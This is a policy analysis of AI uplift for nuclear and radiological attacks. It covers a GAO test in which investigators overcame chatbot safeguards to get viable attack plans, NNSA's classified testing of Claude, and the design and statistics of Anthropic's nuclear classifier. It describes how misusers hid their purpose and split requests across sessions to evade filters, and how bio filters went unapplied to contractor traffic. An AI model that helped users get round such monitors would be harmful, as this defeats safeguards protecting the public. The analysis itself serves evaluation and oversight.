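Livermore's physicists had to find and interpret the literature themselves, but in a test by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), chatbots did much of that work. Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, had asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI tools. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), investigators tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok without telling the companies. Two chatbots produced plans for using a homemade explosive device to cause mass casualties. The other two produced plans for attacking the electrical grid, one with a drone and one with firearms. Each plan took less than 12 hours to produce. In every test, the chatbot's safeguards triggered and the investigators overcame them.

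GAO tested no nuclear or radiological scenario. The investigators randomly assigned each chatbot to either the explosives or the grid scenario and tested it once, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

All four plans included a location in a major American city, and three suggested when to attack. To find out whether the plans would work, the investigators did further research, visited the sites and interviewed experts, including the commander of a big-city fire department's bomb squad. Kevin Walsh, a director at GAO, said the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026).

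The site visits also revealed mistakes in the plans. Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, reported that one plan had roads in the wrong place, and that high walls at another site would have made the targets difficult to see. GAO still judged the plans viable. As at Livermore, this was expert opinion about untested plans, since nobody built a device or attacked a substation.

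GAO ran each chatbot once on one scenario, so the results can't show which product is safest, and it did not disclose which chatbot produced which plan. Anthropic objected to comparing the models and said it could not verify the findings, though it accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system. Google replied that GAO had tested earlier models. All four companies said they had improved their products since. One of them reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts and counted about a third of its model's replies as benign answers and another third as refusals. Walsh was unimpressed because the investigators had still got what they were after, and he has a point, since failed requests matter little to a user who wants only one plan.

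GAO's most important finding for the argument about public information is that the chatbots' information was not new. In GAO's view, the chatbots helped by assembling the information into workable plans within hours, when the same work would otherwise take weeks or months. This is plausible, but GAO did not measure it. All four tests used a chatbot, so no investigator attempted the same task with a search engine for comparison. The size of the uplift depends on the "weeks or months" figure, which is an estimate. GAO warned that the time could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

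### Faster planning and scarce plutonium

Neither experiment used secret information, and in both, experts judged the result good enough to be dangerous. Together they make it hard to argue that a model is harmless because its training data contained no secrets. Dobson and Selden's result in particular is a problem for Heidy Khlaaf's objection that a nuclear classifier is moot without such data.

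A chatbot may not speed up work on a nuclear weapon as much as it speeds up work on a homemade bomb. The Livermore physicists later divided their progress into three phases. In the first they learned the basic concepts, which others had already published. In the second they turned these into a rough design with numbers, and in the third they did the long calculations behind the final version. The gain that GAO described, gathering scattered public facts and putting them in order, fits the first phase best. A model might do that part in an afternoon. The office's test doesn't show whether a model could also do the later calculations, because neither of its scenarios needed anything comparable. It would be rash to assume that current models could not.

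Suppose a country with no plutonium needs eight years to build a reactor and extract enough for a bomb. Its physicists need three years to design the bomb, which they can do in the meantime. An AI model that cut the design work to three weeks would save some money on salaries, but the country would still get its first bomb after eight years.

Speed could matter a great deal, however, to a group that has already stolen the material, because the authorities would be looking for it and every month spent on the design would give them another month to find it. The number of people needed could also matter a great deal, since a group that must recruit three physicists as good as Dobson will probably fail or recruit an informer. Livermore's experiment suggests that its imaginary country needed talent more than information for the design. GAO reported how quickly the chatbots worked but had no way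 to measure how much talent they replaced, which may matter more to a small group than the time saved.

Mistakes are also harder to recover from in a nuclear project. A bomb-maker working with ordinary chemicals can throw away a bad batch and start again, but a group with just enough stolen plutonium for one weapon can't test its design without using up the weapon. Relying on a model that gets most of a plan right but puts the roads in the wrong place would be risky for such a group unless someone in it could catch the errors, and that person would need much of the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

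Real attempts to build advanced weapons with a chatbot's help are so far poor evidence of how much information helps an attacker. According to ABC News, a leading AI company disclosed in September 2026 that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model's help. They may have failed because the model refused or misled them, or because missiles are hard to make. Only the last explanation would support the view that information is the smaller part of building a weapon.

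### Radiological devices

GAO's findings apply better to dirty bombs than to nuclear weapons, because its experts thought two chatbots had given adequate instructions for ordinary explosives, which a dirty bomb also uses. The chatbots also suggested a target and timing, which would matter in much the same way for a dirty bomb. Such planning is a larger share of the work for a dirty bomb than for a nuclear weapon, so faster planning should shorten the project by more.

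Getting material is still an obstacle to building a dirty bomb, though a smaller one than for a nuclear weapon. Many more places hold radioactive sources than hold plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and they guard them less heavily, but most of those sources would be useless in a dirty bomb. An attacker would have to find a suitable source, take it from its owner and avoid a dangerous dose while handling it, and GAO tested none of these steps. A chatbot might help with the first by sorting through public records, as some experts fear it could for nuclear plants, but whether it would help with the other two is uncertain.

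The weapon design secrets deleted from the Nth Country reports hardly matter for radiological devices. A company could largely judge a model's answers about these devices by consulting a bomb technician, a radiation safety specialist and someone who knows how licensees guard their sources. Some of what these experts know is sensitive, but few of them would need a Q clearance to know it. The argument that public information reduces the need for government secrets is therefore fairly strong for radiological threats.

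### Who can check the answer

For nuclear weapons the argument has a gap, because an attacker and a tester need different things. Dobson and Selden could design a bomb from public sources, but those sources couldn't tell them how well it would work. They thought they knew the yield, but Eby and Germain, who had secret computer codes and years of experience, thought their confidence was misplaced. An attacker may be able to accept that uncertainty, but a tester's whole job is to decide whether a model's answer is dangerous. With only public sources, the tester is in the same position as Dobson and Selden were before the laboratory gave them their results.

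Testers also have more to look for because a selection of public facts can be dangerous. If only secrets were dangerous, a company could concentrate on keeping them out of its training data. As it is, someone also has to know which selections of public facts are dangerous. Livermore's deleted bibliography, which the government still holds, is a small example of such knowledge.

GAO could check its explosives plans by asking a fire department. Many cities have bomb squads, and laws on nuclear secrets don't stop a commander from telling an auditor that a device would go off. An auditor with a nuclear weapon design from a chatbot would have had to take it to the Energy Department or one of its laboratories. Experts there could have judged the design, but they could not have told a company without clearances which parts were right.

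## What NNSA's secret tests of Claude can and cannot show

When NNSA tested Claude, it kept the questions, answers and judging inside the government, so an agency physicist could legally compare Claude's answers with classified data. Anthropic received only a summary of the results, and the public learned little more than that the tests took place.

### From the agreement to the later models

Anthropic has given two starting dates for the work. Its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 dates the company's formal partnership with NNSA to February 2024. Anthropic wrote in an August 2025 post that the partnership began "last April", which must mean April 2024, because the post also describes a year of testing. Axios had also reported an April start. The dates are compatible if the two sides reached an agreement in February and began testing in April. Claude 3 Sonnet, the model they started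 with, came out in March 2024, between the two dates.

The tests first required installing Claude on a computer system approved for top-secret information. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. Amazon has run cloud services for top-secret government work since 2014, so NNSA presumably did not have to build a secure system for Claude. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top-secret environment.

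NNSA staff then questioned the model themselves. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) attributes this arrangement to the unique sensitivity of information about nuclear weapons. Anthropic shared what it had learned from looking for other weapons risks in its models, and NNSA adapted those methods to nuclear questions, so in principle each side supplied expertise the other lacked.

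After testing, NNSA sent Anthropic what the company calls "high-level metrics and guidance". About a year into the tests, this feedback led to the list of warning signs that Anthropic used for its classifier.

The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and to include a second model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but testing continued after that. Anthropic wrote in March 2025, when its newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, that NNSA was evaluating Claude. It wrote in August that the evaluations were continuing, but it did not name the models in either post. In its announcements, Anthropic has therefore linked only two models to the tests by name, and it replaced both long ago.

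Accounts also differ on what the partnership was for. In August 2025 Axios reported that it was meant to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments, whereas earlier accounts described the top-secret environment only as the place where the testing happened. The reporter may have compressed the story, but Anthropic had a commercial interest in secure government systems. A week before it announced the NNSA pilot in November 2024, it had launched a partnership with Amazon and the software company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. Testing whether Claude would help a stranger build a bomb is very different from testing whether officials can trust it with their secrets, and a good result on one test would be weak evidence about the other.

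### Why the model had to go to the secrets

A weapons expert who tested Claude over the internet would have to leave out many of the best questions. Often the quickest way to test whether someone understands a design problem is to ask about a detail known only to people who have solved it. Such a question can itself contain Restricted Data, and typing it into Anthropic's ordinary service would send a nuclear secret to the company's server.

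Follow-up questions would be an even bigger problem. Suppose Claude describes a process in five steps and gets the fourth one wrong. A tester wants to know whether Claude can correct the mistake once it is pointed out, because a persistent user might happen to raise the same objection. But if the tester points to the fourth step, everyone who can read the conversation learns that the other four may be right.

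NNSA could have protected its secrets more simply by having Anthropic's staff put unclassified questions to Claude and send the transcripts to a secure room for NNSA to judge. But its experts would then have been judging conversations they had not held themselves, and an official would have had to clear each follow-up question before it left the room. The physicists in Livermore's Nth Country Experiment lost a lot of time in much the same way because they had to put all their requests in writing.

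Moving the model into the secure system let the testers ask any question and record their assessments of the answers. To do this, Anthropic had to place a copy of the model's weights there. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and developers guard them closely because anyone who steals them has the model.

The secure setting may also have affected the results. Top-secret networks are normally cut off from the public internet, so the Claude that NNSA tested probably could not search the web, but Anthropic gave Opus 4 search and research tools when it tested the model's knowledge of biological weapons. The difference could matter a great deal. The Government Accountability Office's investigators found that chatbots can make public information more dangerous by collecting and organising it, so a model tested without a search tool may look safer than it is when customers use it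 with one.

Installing a model in a classified environment takes time, and the developer has to do it again for every release. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and in November NNSA still had three months left in the pilot to test it.

### What the system cards disclose

The Opus 4 card covers nuclear and radiological risk in one paragraph. In it, Anthropic states that it runs no evaluations of its own in this area, that NNSA evaluates its models, and that it does not publish the results. Anthropic adds that the results help it and NNSA develop safeguards, and ends by praising the partnership.

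Anthropic printed almost exactly the same nuclear paragraph in its November *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and its February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. Its models had improved considerably in the meantime. In May 2025 the company could not tell whether Opus 4 had passed its threshold for giving significant help with weapons to people who have only basic technical training. By February 2026 Opus 4.6 had met the threshold on all but one of the biological tests for that level. Since the nuclear paragraph barely changed, Anthropic would probably have printed it whatever NNSA found.

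The paragraph is also about Anthropic's models in general, so a reader of the Opus 4.6 card can't tell whether NNSA tested Opus 4.6 before its release, after it, or not at all.

The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, lists evaluations for chemical and biological weapons but no longer has a section on nuclear or radiological ones. This probably follows from a change in the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing catastrophic risks. The 2025 version set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together. The weapons thresholds in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, cover only chemical and biological weapons.

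NNSA's tests may well have continued anyway. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework, required by California law, that did cover radiological and nuclear threats. But the old paragraph had at least confirmed with each major release that somebody was responsible for checking.

### What outsiders cannot learn

Anthropic published much more about biological weapons than about NNSA's tests, and the Opus 4 card gives enough detail for readers to compare a result with the company's risk thresholds. In one trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 per cent and the Opus 4 group 63 per cent, each plus or minus 13 points.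 Anthropic reported this as an uplift of 2.53 times. It had explained before giving the scores that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk.

Sceptical readers can use these numbers to judge both the trial and Anthropic's decision. If the plus-or-minus figures are margins of error, the true averages could be as far apart as 12 and 76 per cent, a more than sixfold uplift, or as close as 38 and 50 per cent, an uplift of about 1.3 times. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range includes both safe and dangerous results, so the trial was too small to settle the question. Anthropic also considered the score too close to call and released Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution.

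NNSA and Anthropic have not disclosed how many people questioned Claude in the nuclear tests, and members of a small panel can disagree sharply. When three chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 in 2026, two considered its help comparable to that of a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it a score of zero. If only one person judged Claude in the nuclear tests, the result could have depended on who that person was.

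The number and subject of the questions are also secret. NNSA may have asked about everything from warhead design to dirty bombs and attacks on power plants, or only about weapons design, where its clearances matter most.

It is also unknown whether anyone attempted the same tasks without Claude, a comparison that the Government Accountability Office's test lacked. If no one did, NNSA's staff would have had to estimate what a person could have found elsewhere. They are well placed to do that for weapons design, but they may overestimate how easily a beginner could find and understand things they have known for years.

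What the tests can show also depends on which version of Claude NNSA used. When Anthropic wanted to avoid refusals in its biology tests, it used a "helpful-only" model, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests. If NNSA had only the public version, a reassuring score might have been due more to refusals than to a lack of dangerous knowledge, and someone who got around the refusals could still have obtained dangerous help.

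It is also unclear what test result would have caused concern. The 2025 policy set one threshold for all four kinds of weapon, but Anthropic explained how it applied that threshold almost entirely in terms of biology. The next level up concerns help to government weapons programmes, and the Opus 4.5 card describes it only in terms of a state's biological programme improving from the second tier to the first. There was therefore no published standard for judging an NNSA finding that Claude could speed up a state's nuclear programme.

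Outsiders do not know whether NNSA's results ever delayed a release. They can't have delayed Claude 3 Sonnet, which was already on sale when the testing began. The testing of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still under way months after its launch. In a March 2025 post, Anthropic wrote that the AI safety institutes of the United States and Britain had both tested models before release, and that it drew on their analysis when it chose the safety level for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It made no such statement there about NNSA. The agency's tests therefore look, at least in the first year, more like a study of products already in use than a check on their release.

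### Reasons for secrecy

Some of the secrecy is unavoidable. Secrecy law probably covers any transcript in which Claude correctly states classified information, and the testers' questions and their notes on Claude's mistakes could reveal just as much.

Publishing a score can do harm even without details of the test. If NNSA announced that a certain model was good at explaining bomb design, people who wanted to build a bomb would know which model to use. Publishing only reassuring results wouldn't solve this, because if NNSA did so for three models and then said nothing about a fourth, people would infer that the fourth had done badly. Never publishing results is therefore easier to defend than publishing some of them, although it can look evasive.

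These reasons don't cover everything that NNSA and Anthropic have withheld. A terrorist would gain nothing from learning how many people tested Claude, how long they spent, whether they used a version without refusals, or whether they finished before its release. Anthropic has disclosed this kind of detail about biology tests. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists spent three days questioning versions of Opus 4 with and without refusals, and they noted substantially increased risk in some parts of the path to a weapon. Anthropic published that conclusion in general terms, and it is hard to see how doing so would help an attacker. The law is stricter for nuclear information, and NNSA would have a say in any statement, but a few lines about the size and timing of the tests would very probably be lawful.

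Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has much incentive to publish details of the tests. Anthropic would have to explain a bad result or a late test to its customers, and NNSA depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access to the models. Both have called the partnership a success, and it may be one, but they would have the same reasons to say so if the tests were weak.

Secrecy also limits what other developers can learn from the tests. Anthropic had planned to share its findings with other organisations, but if it had only high-level metrics, it could tell them little about the substance. Laboratories with cleared staff could learn more from NNSA directly, an option not open to a rival AI company without clearances.

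In 2024, NNSA official Wendin Smith spoke publicly in support of evaluating AI for nuclear and radiological risk, so Anthropic is not the only source for the claim that the agency took part. The tests continued after the pilot, which suggests that NNSA found them worth its staff's time. NNSA and Anthropic then built a classifier together. NNSA may have seen something in Claude's answers that made monitoring seem necessary, but cautious people would have wanted a classifier anyway, since later models were likely to know more.

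Anthropic's continued sale of Claude may mean that NNSA found nothing intolerable, but this is weak evidence because the agency's role in the tests gave it no power to stop a release. In March 2025, Anthropic wrote that its models had not reached the level at which they would substantially raise national security risks, but all the results it cited in support came from cybersecurity and biology.

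### Whether Anthropic could check the verdict

For most catastrophic risks in 2025, one team at Anthropic tested a model and wrote a report, a second team looked for flaws in the report, and the chief executive and another senior officer decided which safeguards the model needed. The second team could do this for biology because the company held the underlying results, but for nuclear risk it had only NNSA's summary to criticise.

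Suppose NNSA reported that a new model had scored slightly lower than the previous one. The new model might know less about weapons, it might refuse more often, or the testers might have asked harder questions. Anthropic would want to respond differently in each case, but might not be able to distinguish them from a high-level metric. A cleared employee could read the details and advise colleagues in general terms, but the colleagues would then be trusting the employee as they had trusted NNSA.

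Anthropic could check some parts of the testing without learning any secrets. It knows better than NNSA how to get a model to perform at its best, and could ask how many times the testers repeated each question, what they did after a refusal and which tools the model had. It could also give NNSA an older, weaker model and a newer one without saying which was which. If the testers consistently rated the newer one as more capable, their scores would reflect at least some real difference in capability. Anthropic would still need NNSA's judgement on whether the newer model was dangerous. Whether the two sides tried anything like this is not public.

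Outside reviewers would face the same limit. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic committed to working towards having independent experts review its risk reports and comment on them publicly. They would receive nearly complete versions, but Anthropic could still remove material it cannot legally share. Even a reviewer who saw everything the company had on nuclear risk would very likely see little more than NNSA's summary. That reviewer could confirm that Anthropic had reported the summary honestly, but not that NNSA was right.

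Lack of access to restricted information had already been a problem for Anthropic in biology, where it ran many of the tests itself. In the Opus 4.5 card, the company said it had a limited understanding of the relevant threat actors and their capabilities, partly because of "information access restrictions". This left it less sure than it wanted to be that the model fell below the threshold for helping state programmes. On nuclear weapons, Anthropic had neither the restricted information nor full results, so its confidence in the verdict depended on how much it trusted NNSA.

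That confidence is more reasonable for the physics than for questioning a language model, where the agency was adapting borrowed methods. The most likely serious mistake is therefore that the testers failed to draw out information that Claude could have given, which would have made the model look safer than it was.

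## How the nuclear classifier was built, tested and used

A classifier gives some protection if NNSA's testers underestimated Claude, because it screens for worrying conversations regardless of how good the model's answers are. Work on one began after about a year of secret testing, so around April 2025. About four months later, on August 21, Anthropic announced the classifier, which was already running on some of Claude's traffic.

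### The list of warning signs

NNSA first used what its staff had learned from questioning Claude to write a list of "nuclear risk indicators", Anthropic's term for signs that a conversation may be about developing a nuclear weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic has not published the list. Our guess, based on the list's purpose, is that an indicator might concern the subject of a question, how much detail the user wants or the reason they give for asking.

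NNSA wrote the list of warning signs at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, which probably made the classifier less accurate. Suppose NNSA is worried about users trying to learn a secret number. It can't list the number or describe too exactly what the number is for. If it lists the wider subject instead, the classifier will flag students who ask about that subject for ordinary reasons, but if it leaves the subject off, the classifier will miss someone who is after the number. NNSA must have faced some version of this choice for every item close to a secret.

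The list also seems narrower than NNSA's tests, which were meant to cover radiological as well as nuclear risk. Anthropic described the indicators only in terms of weapons development and gave its detection rate for "nuclear weapons queries". *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* (Salem, 2025), a trade-press report, connected the classifier with dirty bombs, which Anthropic's announcement does not mention. Plans to sabotage a power plant would be harder to cover with such a list. The Frontier Model Forum noted that nuclear-specific knowledge is hard to single out as harmful, because much of the danger comes from getting past the same kinds of barriers that protect other infrastructure.

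### Turning the list into software

Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations in real time, but they did not explain how it works internally. One common method is to give a language model the list as written instructions and ask it whether a conversation matches. Another is to generate many labelled examples from the list and train a smaller model on them. Instructions are easier to correct, since staff can reword one that causes mistakes, while a small trained model is cheaper to run on a lot of traffic. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts to "train and test" the classifier, which suggests the second method, although the reporter may have used "train" loosely.

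Either method can do more than flag keywords, which the Frontier Model Forum mentions as one possible safeguard in this field. A student with reactor homework, a journalist and a bomb-maker may all write about plutonium, so a useful classifier has to work out from the whole conversation what the user is trying to do. It still can't tell who the user is. A spy who asks only what a scientist would ask would probably get the same label as the scientist, although Axios described the tool as telling the two apart.

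Accounts also differ on what happens to a flagged conversation. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) described a classifier that could block conversations, and Salem also mentioned blocking. Anthropic wrote only of identifying and monitoring them, as part of a broader system for detecting misuse. The difference matters when the classifier wrongly flags someone, such as a history student. Blocking the chat would deny the student an answer, while monitoring would mean that a person or another program looks at the chat, probably without the student ever finding out.

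### Synthetic prompts

Testing the classifier required conversations whose correct labels were already known. Claude's traffic included realistic ones, but Anthropic could not simply give its users' chats to a national security agency. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that a company spokesperson cited privacy as the reason for using invented prompts. NNSA also had realistic material in the records of its own tests, but some of it was presumably classified. Anthropic considered this barrier to sharing information with the agency more challenging than the technical work.

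NNSA and Anthropic worked around this problem by using synthetic prompts. NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign, each with an expected label. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels and gave feedback. Anthropic adjusted its approach in response, and they repeated the cycle to improve precision, the share of flagged conversations that are concerning.

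NNSA saw only invented questions, so it learned nothing about any user. Anthropic received only examples that NNSA was free to share and NNSA's comments on the questions Anthropic had invented. Having NNSA judge questions also helped, because an official can mark a question as worrying without breaking the ban on confirming classified information.

Anthropic's staff could still learn from NNSA's comments that a subject was more sensitive than it looked, for example if NNSA corrected the label on a question they had marked benign. But they probably learned little from a few hundred labels that they had not already learned from the list.

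NNSA could not supply example questions that contained secrets, so the test set presumably had few questions that only an insider would think of asking. This gap matters little for catching an amateur but more for catching someone in a government weapons programme, who might ask about an obscure detail in a way that looks harmless to everyone without a clearance.

The way NNSA checked the labels may also have made the results look better. From Anthropic's description, the agency seems to have seen the classifier's scores alongside the prompts and then confirmed that the scores were right. People who see an answer before they judge a case tend to agree with it. In a stricter test, NNSA's staff would have labeled the prompts without seeing the scores or the expected labels, and the disagreements would then have been counted. Anthropic did not report how often NNSA disagreed or how many rounds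 the two sides went through.

### The test results

Anthropic reported that, in preliminary testing, the classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct.

The company did not publish how many test prompts were concerning and how many were benign, but its percentages imply that about 73 per cent were concerning. The classifier made no mistakes on benign prompts, so every mistake was a concerning prompt that it missed. Those misses were 3.8 per cent of all prompts and 5.2 per cent of concerning ones, and 0.038 / 0.052 is about 0.73. Because the published figures are rounded, the actual share could be anywhere from 71 to 75 per cent.

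FedScoop reported more than 300 prompts. If there were exactly 300, about 219 were concerning and 81 benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones. The smallest total above 300 that fits both percentages exactly is 312, with 12 misses, so 300 is close enough for the calculations that follow.

The result of no false positives rests on those 81 or so benign prompts. When a test finds no errors in *n* tries, statisticians often use the "rule of three", under which the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. Here that is 3/81, or about 3.7 per cent. If the classifier really did flag 3.7 per cent of benign prompts, each one would have a 96.3 per cent chance of passing, and the chance of all 81 passing would be 0.963⁸¹, or just under 5 per cent. That is unlikely, but not unlikely enough to rule out a 3.7 per cent error rate. To bring the upper limit down to 0.1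 per cent, Anthropic would have needed about 3,000 benign prompts with no false flags.

The detection rate is better supported. With 219 concerning prompts, a standard 95 per cent margin of error puts the true rate between about 91 and 97 per cent. The prompts were not a random sample of the conversations the classifier would process in use, though both calculations assume they were.

The 96 per cent overall accuracy in Anthropic's announcement is the least informative figure because it depends heavily on the mix of harmful and benign prompts in the test. A program that flagged every prompt would have scored 73 per cent on this test, but it would be wrong almost every time in real use, where almost all prompts are benign. The two kinds of error are also easy to confuse. Axios first reported that the classifier had labelled 5.2 per cent of benign conversations as harmful, and later corrected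 the story to say that it had labelled 5.2 per cent of harmful conversations as benign.

### Whether tuning and testing shared prompts

All of these figures would be too favourable if Anthropic tested the classifier on the same prompts it had used to improve it, because they would partly measure how well staff had fixed mistakes they already knew about. Anthropic ran the prompts, received comments, refined its approach and repeated the cycle, but it did not specify whether the published figures came from a fresh set of prompts.

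The 11 or so misses are mild evidence that the classifier wasn't simply tuned to pass one fixed set of questions, since a team doing that would probably have eliminated most of them. The absence of false positives is less reassuring, because the development cycle was meant to improve precision, and the direct way to do that is to remove false alarms. A few rounds of work on the same 81 benign prompts could have eliminated false positives on those prompts without helping as much with other benign conversations.

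New prompts in every round would have solved only part of the problem. They would still have come from NNSA's examples, and the classifier was based on NNSA's list, so the test measured how well Anthropic's software reproduced NNSA's idea of a concerning conversation. A classifier that failed this test would be useless, but one that passed could still miss a sign of weapons work that the list left out, because the test prompts probably left it out too. Prompts written by weapons experts who had never seen the list would have been a harder test.

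Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic data consisted of clear examples. Real misusers may make their intentions much less clear. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how the group in Yemen that tried to build missiles with Claude's help hid what its software was for and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed the whole purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The weapons were conventional, but people working on a nuclear weapon are unlikely to be more open about it. A classifier that scores 94.8 per cent on prompts written to be recognisably concerning could do much worse on prompts from people who hide their purpose.

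### What the rates would mean in a million conversations

Even if the classifier performed as well in use as it did in the test, most of its alarms could be false, because very few real conversations are about building nuclear weapons. Anthropic has not published the numbers needed to calculate the share of false alarms, so the numbers in the following example are assumed, except for the detection rate.

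If 100 out of a million conversations are concerning, the classifier, with a detection rate of 94.8 per cent, catches about 95 of them and misses about five. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the 999,900 benign conversations, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are concerning, is about 9 per cent. At a false positive rate of 3.7 per cent, it raises about 37,000 false alarms and its precision is about 0.3 per cent.

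A test with 81 benign prompts and no false positives is compatible with both rates. If one person spent ten minutes checking each flagged conversation, the work would take about a month full-time at the lower rate and about three years at the higher rate.

The larger figure is probably too pessimistic for Claude's traffic as a whole. Most people ask about things like computer code or recipes, which a reasonable classifier would almost never mistake for weapons work. The benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects, so the 3.7 per cent limit applies best to such conversations. If one conversation in 100 touched on a nuclear subject, which is another assumption, there would be about 370 false alarms and precision would be about 20 per cent.

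Precision also depends on how many people are seeking help with weapons. If ten of the million conversations were concerning instead of 100, and the false positive rate were again 0.1 per cent, precision would drop from 9 per cent to about 1 per cent, even with the same classifier. A company therefore can't work out from a test's detection and false positive rates alone how much of its reviewers' time the classifier will waste.

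A company can tolerate low precision in an initial screen if it has a good way of checking the flags. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes a separate safeguard that works this way. A classifier that uses little compute screens every exchange, and a more accurate one that uses more compute checks only what the first has flagged. The first can produce more false positives because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal. Suppose a second check like this correctly dismissed 99 per cent of the 1,000 false alarms and wrongly dismissed five of the 95 real cases. Reviewers would receive about ten false alarms and 90 real cases, so precision would rise from 9 to 90 per cent.

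### The classifier on real traffic

Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experimental addition to its safeguards, on an undisclosed percentage of Claude's traffic. The number of concerning conversations it could catch depended on this percentage as much as on the detection rate. If the classifier had monitored a tenth of the million conversations in the example, it would have seen about ten of the 100 concerning ones and caught nine or ten of those. It would not have checked the other 90. Monitoring a sample is a sensible way to test new software and learn how often such conversations occur, but it is a weak defence against any particular misuser, because there is a good chance that the classifier would never check that person's conversations.

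Anthropic reported that the classifier performed well in use, even though real conversations were more complex and surprising than the synthetic ones. It cited two episodes as evidence but did not disclose the detection rate or false positive rate in live use, or how many conversations the classifier had flagged.

When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic did not specify the events, but they were probably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. If so, the classifier was running about two months before the company announced it. Anthropic then reviewed groups of the flagged conversations together, using what it calls hierarchical summarisation, and correctly identified them as harmless discussions of current events. A question about how close a country is to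 a bomb might look suspicious by itself, but much less so next to 50 others from the same week about the same air strikes.

The episode shows that the false positive rate in real use was above zero, which the test had left open. In the same post, Anthropic had taken the test result to suggest that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions. The false flags were on news, not coursework, so they don't directly contradict this, but they make it harder to rely on. They also suggest that the false positive rate changes over time, because the classifier had stayed the same while its users began to discuss news that nobody writing the benign prompts could have known about.

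Anthropic similarly concluded that synthetic data doesn't capture grey areas well and that several tools work better together. It did not report how many false flags there were or whether summarisation corrected all of them, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. A second step such as summarisation can also wrongly dismiss a serious conversation because it resembles the harmless ones around it.

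In the other episode, Anthropic's own red teamers were routinely testing the company's systems with deliberately concerning prompts and did not know that the classifier was running. It flagged their prompts as potentially harmful. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red teamers had not helped Anthropic and NNSA refine the classifier. But they worked for the company that had built it and were trying to write concerning prompts, so their prompts were probably closer to the clear cases in the test than to the messages of someone hiding a real project.

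Anthropic did not report how many of the red teamers' prompts the classifier missed. It also did not describe any case where the classifier caught a customer seeking help with a nuclear weapon. There may have been no such case, or the company may have had good reason not to disclose one.

The red teamers had accidentally run the kind of test that could measure the classifier's detection rate in live traffic. Searching real traffic for missed conversations would be close to hopeless. In the example, the classifier missed five conversations among nearly a million it left unflagged. Someone who read 10,000 of those at random would have about a 5 per cent chance of finding any of the five. If Anthropic instead had outsiders plant a few hundred conversations in its traffic, it could count how many the classifier flagged. It would have to choose the outsiders carefully, because the result would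 depend on how realistically they behaved.

### After August 2025

Anthropic appears to have published no performance figures for the classifier since the announcement. Its September 2026 report on misuse covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including biological misuse and conventional weapons, but not nuclear weapons. This omission is only weak evidence that nobody tried, because Anthropic selected the cases as the most notable and novel it had found, and it or the government might prefer not to discuss a nuclear one. The report also announced new classifiers to detect and block traffic related to high-yield explosives and weapons development. It is unclear whether these overlap with the nuclear classifier.

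A classifier's detection rate applies only to conversations that reach it, so a test like the one with NNSA would not reveal traffic that bypasses the classifier. Anthropic's biological classifiers had this problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that, from May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on traffic from the platforms that Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models, because a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms and generated some 133 million exchanges.

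### Who supplied what

NNSA and the national laboratories judged which conversations should cause concern, and expressed that judgement in the list, the example prompts and their comments on the classifier's labels. The Frontier Model Forum considers nuclear security experts uniquely able to describe credible threats without revealing sensitive details, and NNSA's work seems a good example. Anthropic supplied the software, generated most of the test prompts, ran the classifier on its traffic and added the summarisation step that corrected the false flags.

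Anthropic reviewed the flagged conversations itself and wrote that it had "ultimately determined" the Middle East chats to be benign. It had designed the process so that NNSA would not see user data, so the agency's knowledge shaped the classifier only before it went into use. This arrangement is good enough for chats about the news, which anyone can recognise, but it may not be for a chat in which a user with technical training gets detailed answers about weapons design. Anthropic's reviewer would be unable to tell whether those answers were right, which was the company's original problem. Anthropic could pass such a case to the authorities, as it does with some other misuse, but it would first have to recognise that the case was serious.

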